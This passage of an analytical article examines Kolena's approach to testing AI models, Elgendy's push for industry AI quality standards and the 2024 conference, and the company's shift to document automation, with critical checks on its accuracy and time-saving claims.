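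Splitting the data also leaves fewer images for each score. If a model finds 40 guns out of 100, its true rate in that situation could plausibly be from about 30% to 50%. With 500 images and the same score, the range narrows to about 36% to 44%. In a similar example from codecentric, a German software firm, a score of 80% on 100 examples has a range of 72% to 88%.

A hundred images would have been enough to catch the empty-bin problem, because a fall from 98 to 40 is far too large to be chance. A fall from 98 to 95 on that many images could easily be chance, but it might matter a great deal for a weapon detector. Hart suggested a few hundred to a few thousand images for a regression test, which is reasonable for common situations but expensive for rare ones. Kolena acknowledges in its documentation that detailed tests are costly to create and often require labelling many images by hand. The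 company said it built its product to reduce that work.

The more cases a team checks, the more will look worse by chance. Suppose two models are equally good and the team checks 20 independent cases, each with a 5% chance of a false warning. The chance of at least one false warning is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 200 cases, the team should expect about ten false warnings. A rule that no score may fall at all would block almost every release.

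Kolena's *Machine Learning Testing in 2024* (2024) suggested weights, minimum scores and rules against regressions, but it did not discuss differences between models that arise by chance. Elgendy told Cerebral Valley that customers mark certain tests as critical and concentrate on models that do not get worse on those. This helps somewhat, because a short list chosen in advance produces fewer false warnings than a search through every possible slice. A team could also retest any surprising result on new images before rejecting a model.

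These difficulties are good reasons to use the method carefully, but not to go back to a single score. It is less clear how much Kolena's version improved its customers' products. Elgendy said that Rad AI, which makes software for radiologists, cut its model failures in use by 70% to 80% within a few months and became 10 to 15 times more productive. He calculated that removing 70% of the errors from a model that is right 99% of the time would make it right 99.7% of the time. He did not say how Rad AI counted failures or what else it changed in those months, so new data or better models may have contributed as much as Kolena's tests.

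## How did Kolena move from AI quality standards to document automation?

In 2023 and 2024, Elgendy campaigned for shared standards that AI products would have to meet before release. By 2026, Kolena was selling software that reads leases and insurance claims. Elgendy says the company made this change because people at its own conference on standards asked for software like this.

### Verify first, then trust

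Soon after Kolena's September 2023 funding round, Elgendy argued for AI quality standards in *Letter From the CEO*. He reversed the Cold War maxim "trust, but verify", arguing that people have to verify AI before they can trust it. He also argued that three groups lacked the tests to do so.

Builders increasingly add their own features to a large model that another company trained. They can see little of how that model works, so they can't promise their colleagues or customers a reliable product. Buyers see a score of 99% and assume it covers their needs, but the task they care about most may be in the other 1%, like Synapse's gun in an empty bin. Regulators can monitor a model in use, but they have no good tests to require before release.

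Elgendy compared this to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dropping clinical trials and only watching drugs after doctors had prescribed them. In a trial, researchers give a drug to a limited number of volunteers under supervision and can stop if it does harm. Monitoring a drug after sale finds a problem only after it has harmed patients. The FDA uses both methods because a side effect that affects one patient in 50,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 3,000.

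This is a good argument for testing before release, but a general AI model is harder to test than a drug because the company can change it at any time and customers use it for purposes nobody specified. Elgendy also overstated the gap, since the FDA was already reviewing many AI medical devices before they went on sale.

In 2024 Elgendy told Silicon Republic that lawmakers and regulators were "not in a position to keep pace" with AI. He wanted companies in the industry to write, apply and update the standards. He did not oppose regulation, and said that since its founding Kolena had followed guidance from the EU and NIST, the US standards agency.

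A company that sells testing tools gains if everyone has to test, and companies that write their own standards can choose ones they already meet. Elgendy told MLOps Community that builders, regulators and toolmakers all had to take part. Regulators would speak for the public, and toolmakers would automate the checks so that builders didn't lose time to paperwork.

That answers only part of the objection. Regulators could reject a weak standard, but the toolmakers are companies like Kolena, with the same interest in more testing. Elgendy also expected to let each provider set its own acceptable scores, at least at first, and those are the part a company would most like to control. Slow lawmaking is a good reason to let industry draft the technical details, but it is a weak reason to let companies decide what counts as a pass.

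### Two pens and a bank's chatbot

Elgendy said Kolena began thinking about quality after chief technology officer Andrew Shi remarked in a design meeting that the company gave its customers testing, not quality.

Elgendy explained the difference with two pens. A $1 pen only has to write for a couple of months, while people might expect a $100 pen to last for years or work in severe weather. The cheap pen can therefore meet its standard even if the expensive one fails to meet its own.

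Elgendy defines a quality AI product as one that performs as intended, safely, and with no risks that its makers don't know about. A team can test whether a product performs as intended once it has written down what it intends, but nobody can prove that there are no unknown risks, because nobody can be sure that a list of known risks is complete. Synapse had thousands of knives and still didn't know that its detector relied on their cheap handles. I would treat "no unknown risks" as a reason to keep looking, not as a condition that a product can meet.

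A gold standard would turn the definition into a list of requirements and risks for one kind of product in one industry. The developer of a bank's chatbot would open the standards for generative AI, select finance, then select customer support or financial advice, which have different requirements. Each requirement or risk would have a test method, a measure and an acceptable score. Part of the list for a support chatbot might look like this. The time limit follows Elgendy's example, and the other limits are invented.

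| Requirement or risk | Test | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Questions that the bank's documents answer | At least 95% right |
| Speed | Time from question to reply | No more than 7 seconds |
| Invented answers | Questions that the documents don't cover | No more than 1% invented |
| Forbidden financial advice | Requests for advice, including attempts to get around the rules | None in 1,000 tries |
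| Leaks of personal data | Requests for another customer's details | None in 1,000 tries |

Elgendy suggested that acceptable accuracy might range from 70% to 90%, depending on the product. Accuracy in that range could be fine for a chatbot that recommends films, but not for meeting a bank's legal requirements.

Requirements can also conflict. Elgendy's example was Google's Gemini, whose image generator gave some historical figures the wrong ethnicity in early 2024. A test that measured only diversity would have passed those images. He would have included prompts about the founders of the United States to test historical accuracy too. He acknowledged that he did not know how Google had tested the model.

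The podcast's host, Demetrios Brinkmann, asked how the group would avoid adding a fourteenth standard to thirteen that didn't work. Elgendy replied that agreeing on the layout would already be a success, even if people still disagreed about the scores. He had a fair complaint that buyers struggle to compare model cards, the summaries companies publish of their models' performance, because each company picks its own data, measures and risks. A common layout would make the cards easier to compare, but it wouldn't be a standard without agreed limits.

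### The conference and its nine-month programme

Kolena's name is Egyptian slang for "all of us", and Elgendy wanted the standards to be a joint effort too. On 25 June 2024, the company and MLOps Community, a network of people who put machine learning into use, held the AI Quality Conference in San Francisco. Elgendy described it as the start of a nine-month programme with three phases:

1. *Discovery.* Study three areas: robotics, including self-driving vehicles, and generative AI in e-commerce and in finance.
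2. *Definition.* Set out the specifications, risks and acceptable scores for each area, and offer them through some kind of online portal.
3. *Application.* Develop processes and tools that companies could give to their teams.

Before the event, Elgendy promised a government panel with NIST, the Defense Department and the White House. The speaker list on MLOps Community's *AI Quality Conference* page includes staff from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia but only one public official, California state senator Scott Wiener. Other officials may have joined late, but if none did, regulators had a small part in a programme that was supposed to depend on them.

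The attendance figures are hard to reconcile. Kolena's *We Make AI That Delivers Real Value* describes an annual event that brings together "thousands" of people. A month before the conference, MLOps Community's San Francisco chapter reported more than 350 tickets sold and expected to sell out. Neither organiser seems to have published a final count. Several hundred people probably attended in person, and Kolena may have reached "thousands" by including the free online audience.

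By Elgendy's timetable, the programme would have ended around March 2025. There is no sign that it produced a published standard or that the organisers held the conference again. The visible result is a set of about 30 recorded talks, MLOps Community's *AIQCON SAN FRANCISCO 2024* (2024). In one talk, Kolena co-founder Gordon Hart discusses how to establish gold standards.

Other groups did get standards written. MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes AI benchmarks, reports that two international standards on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, have reached the publication stage and cite its benchmarks as examples. This supports Elgendy's view that companies can contribute useful technical work. But these standards cover general methods, such as how to use measurements when checking a system, rather than the score a particular product, such as a bank's chatbot, should reach.

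### Why Kolena changed its business

Elgendy explained the change in Cerebral Valley's *Kolena Introduces AI-agents for Document Analysis and Understanding*. He said developers and business leaders at the conference repeatedly asked Kolena to extend its data quality tools to nontechnical staff. Much of the information they need is in contracts, emails and slides, and finding it by hand takes a lot of time.

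Less than five months later, on 12 November 2024, Kolena launched Restructured, a tool for asking questions about such material. The requests may well have been real, but they probably don't fully explain the move. In the May 2024 podcast, Elgendy had said that testing was hard to sell because data scientists who heard the pitch always answered that they already had something. Document work had many more potential customers, and what they would save was easier to explain.

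Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that Kolena's search sounded compelling, but wondered whether it was strong enough to succeed as a standalone product (*Kolena’s new AI agents enhance unstructured data quality to make LLMs smarter*, 2024).

Elgendy presented Restructured as a replacement for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common way to answer questions from documents. A typical RAG system splits the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question the same way, finds the passages with the most similar lists, and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer.

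Retrieving passages works well for a question that a single passage can answer, such as "Who repairs the roof?", but badly for "What is the total rent across these 300 leases?", because a system that retrieves 20 passages gives the model passages from at most 20 leases. Restructured first put the relevant facts into a structured form, such as a table, and could then calculate with them.

Elgendy told Cerebral Valley that "RAG is going away", but Restructured extended RAG more than it replaced it. It still used the same kind of search by meaning, and SiliconANGLE described it as combining RAG with other methods.

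The customers changed as well. Elgendy first named law firms, consultancies, financial companies and insurers, and in 2025 Kolena's *AI for Legal* still offered the product as Restructured. By February 2026, the company's home page, *AI for Smarter, Faster Business Workflows*, called the product Kolena AI and offered it for jobs such as summarising leases, auditing insurance claims and checking loan files. Much of Kolena's marketing in June 2026 presented it as an alternative to offshore document teams.

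Kolena no longer appears to sell its original product for testing AI models. A March 2026 index of its website lists only document automation. This includes "compliance testing" for banks, which uses the document software and doesn't test AI models. Kolena may still support old customers of the testing product without advertising it.

Kolena's author page listed Elgendy as chief executive in May 2026. He probably still held the job in December, as there had been no announcement of a sale, a closure or a new chief executive. The page also lists 11 articles by him. Ten are about real estate, construction payments or insurance, and the other is the letter on trustworthy AI, in which he promised monthly articles on that subject.

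### From an upload to a cited answer

Kolena's home page shows how the software handles a loss run, an insurer's record of the claims on a policy. A user uploads three PDFs covering different years, and the software identifies the document type and reads the contents. The software has used a library called PyMuPDF for PDFs, according to *Kolena Inc. Leverages PyMuPDF for Advanced PDF Parsing in AI-Driven Platform* (Klein, 2025), written for the library's supplier.

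The user then asks for the top losses, meaning claims with a total cost above $30,000. Kolena says its software rewrites short requests like this into more detailed instructions. The AI extracts each claim's number, policy period, cost and status, drops the smaller claims and sorts the rest by cost. In the example it finds 69 claims above $30,000, the largest of which is an open claim for $143,200. If a document gives no policy period, the AI assumes one year from the policy's start date.

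The displayed rows have numbered citations, with a short explanation of the AI's choices. The user can check a figure against its source, then export the table to Excel or another system.

Checking the $143,200 should take seconds. An assumed policy period is harder to check because it isn't stated in the document, so the user has to notice the assumption in the explanation. Missing claims are even harder to catch, since citations on 69 claims cannot reveal a seventieth that the AI overlooked. According to the explanation, there were also no large claims in 2025–2026, but the user would have to open the file to find out whether that is true or the AI misread it. Synapse had the same difficulty with guns that both the model and the screener missed.

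### Do the new claims pass Elgendy's own test?

Elgendy told Cerebral Valley that Restructured's accuracy approached "95-99% in most scenarios", the kind of number he founded Kolena to challenge. He didn't specify the scenarios, the documents or the measure, and a customer's most important task could fall outside those scenarios.

Kolena now gives buyers the same warning. Its *How to Evaluate AI Document Automation Accuracy* says that "99% accurate" means nothing unless the vendor explains which documents it used, what it measured and how it knew the right answers. It recommends measuring precision, recall and how often the software invents a value, and checking whether each value has a citation.

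Even a true figure of 95% could disappoint a customer. If a summary has *k* fields and the software gets each right with probability *p*, the whole summary is right with probability *pᵏ*, assuming the errors are independent. *Underwriting Summary Accuracy*, by the rival vendor FurtherAI, applies this formula to summaries with 32 fields. At 95% accuracy per field, 19.4% of summaries are completely right, and at 99%, 72.5% are. As FurtherAI points out, a bad scan tends to cause many errors in one document, so the share of fully correct summaries should be higher than the formula gives. Even so, products at the two ends of the range Elgendy gave would differ greatly in how many summaries they get completely right.

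The claimed time savings are just as vague. Kolena writes in *2-Week Free Trial* that customers report saving 70% to 90% of their time within a month, but doesn't explain who measured the savings or whether they account for time spent checking the results. If a person needs four hours to summarise a lease, a 90% saving leaves 24 minutes, too little to check 32 fields at a minute each. A 70% saving leaves 72 minutes, which is more believable if someone checks every field.

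Reports of one customer's results also differed. Elgendy told Cerebral Valley that a "top-tier law firm" had cut the time it spent on case discovery by "over 60%", while SiliconANGLE reported "up to 80%" for what seems to be the same firm. Both could be right if 80% was the best case, but neither source explains how the figure was measured.

### What remains of the testing idea

Source citations are the clearest link between Kolena's document product and its earlier work. The earlier product helped engineers find the situations in which a model failed, and citations now help users catch a wrong answer in a single document. Kolena's *Why AI Document Extraction Needs Source Citations (Not Just Data)* gives the example of a borrower's income of $214,000, linked to line 22 of a tax return. If the AI has read the wrong line, the lender can see and correct the mistake without rereading the whole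 return.

A citation does not prove that the AI used the source. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) treats citation and use as separate questions, and measures a document's influence by removing it and seeing how the answer changes. The distinction matters little for a single number, because the lender only needs to know that the number is on the cited line and is the right kind of income. It matters more for a summary that draws on several documents, where a link may support one sentence but not the conclusion. People may also check less carefully when an answer comes with links.

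Kolena's *Best AI Document Automation Platforms in 2026* ranks its own product and 15 others on criteria that include citations and audit trails, both of which Kolena sells. These criteria are reasonable, but Kolena is setting the standard by which its own product is judged.

Kolena's advice on trials also keeps part of its old method. Kolena tells buyers to use their own documents, including handwritten notes, poor scans and leases with several amendments, and to compare the output with answers prepared by their experts. A buyer who does this has a test set and can score each kind of document separately. Kolena's guide covers only the decision to buy, but customers should also keep the documents as a regression test for later versions.
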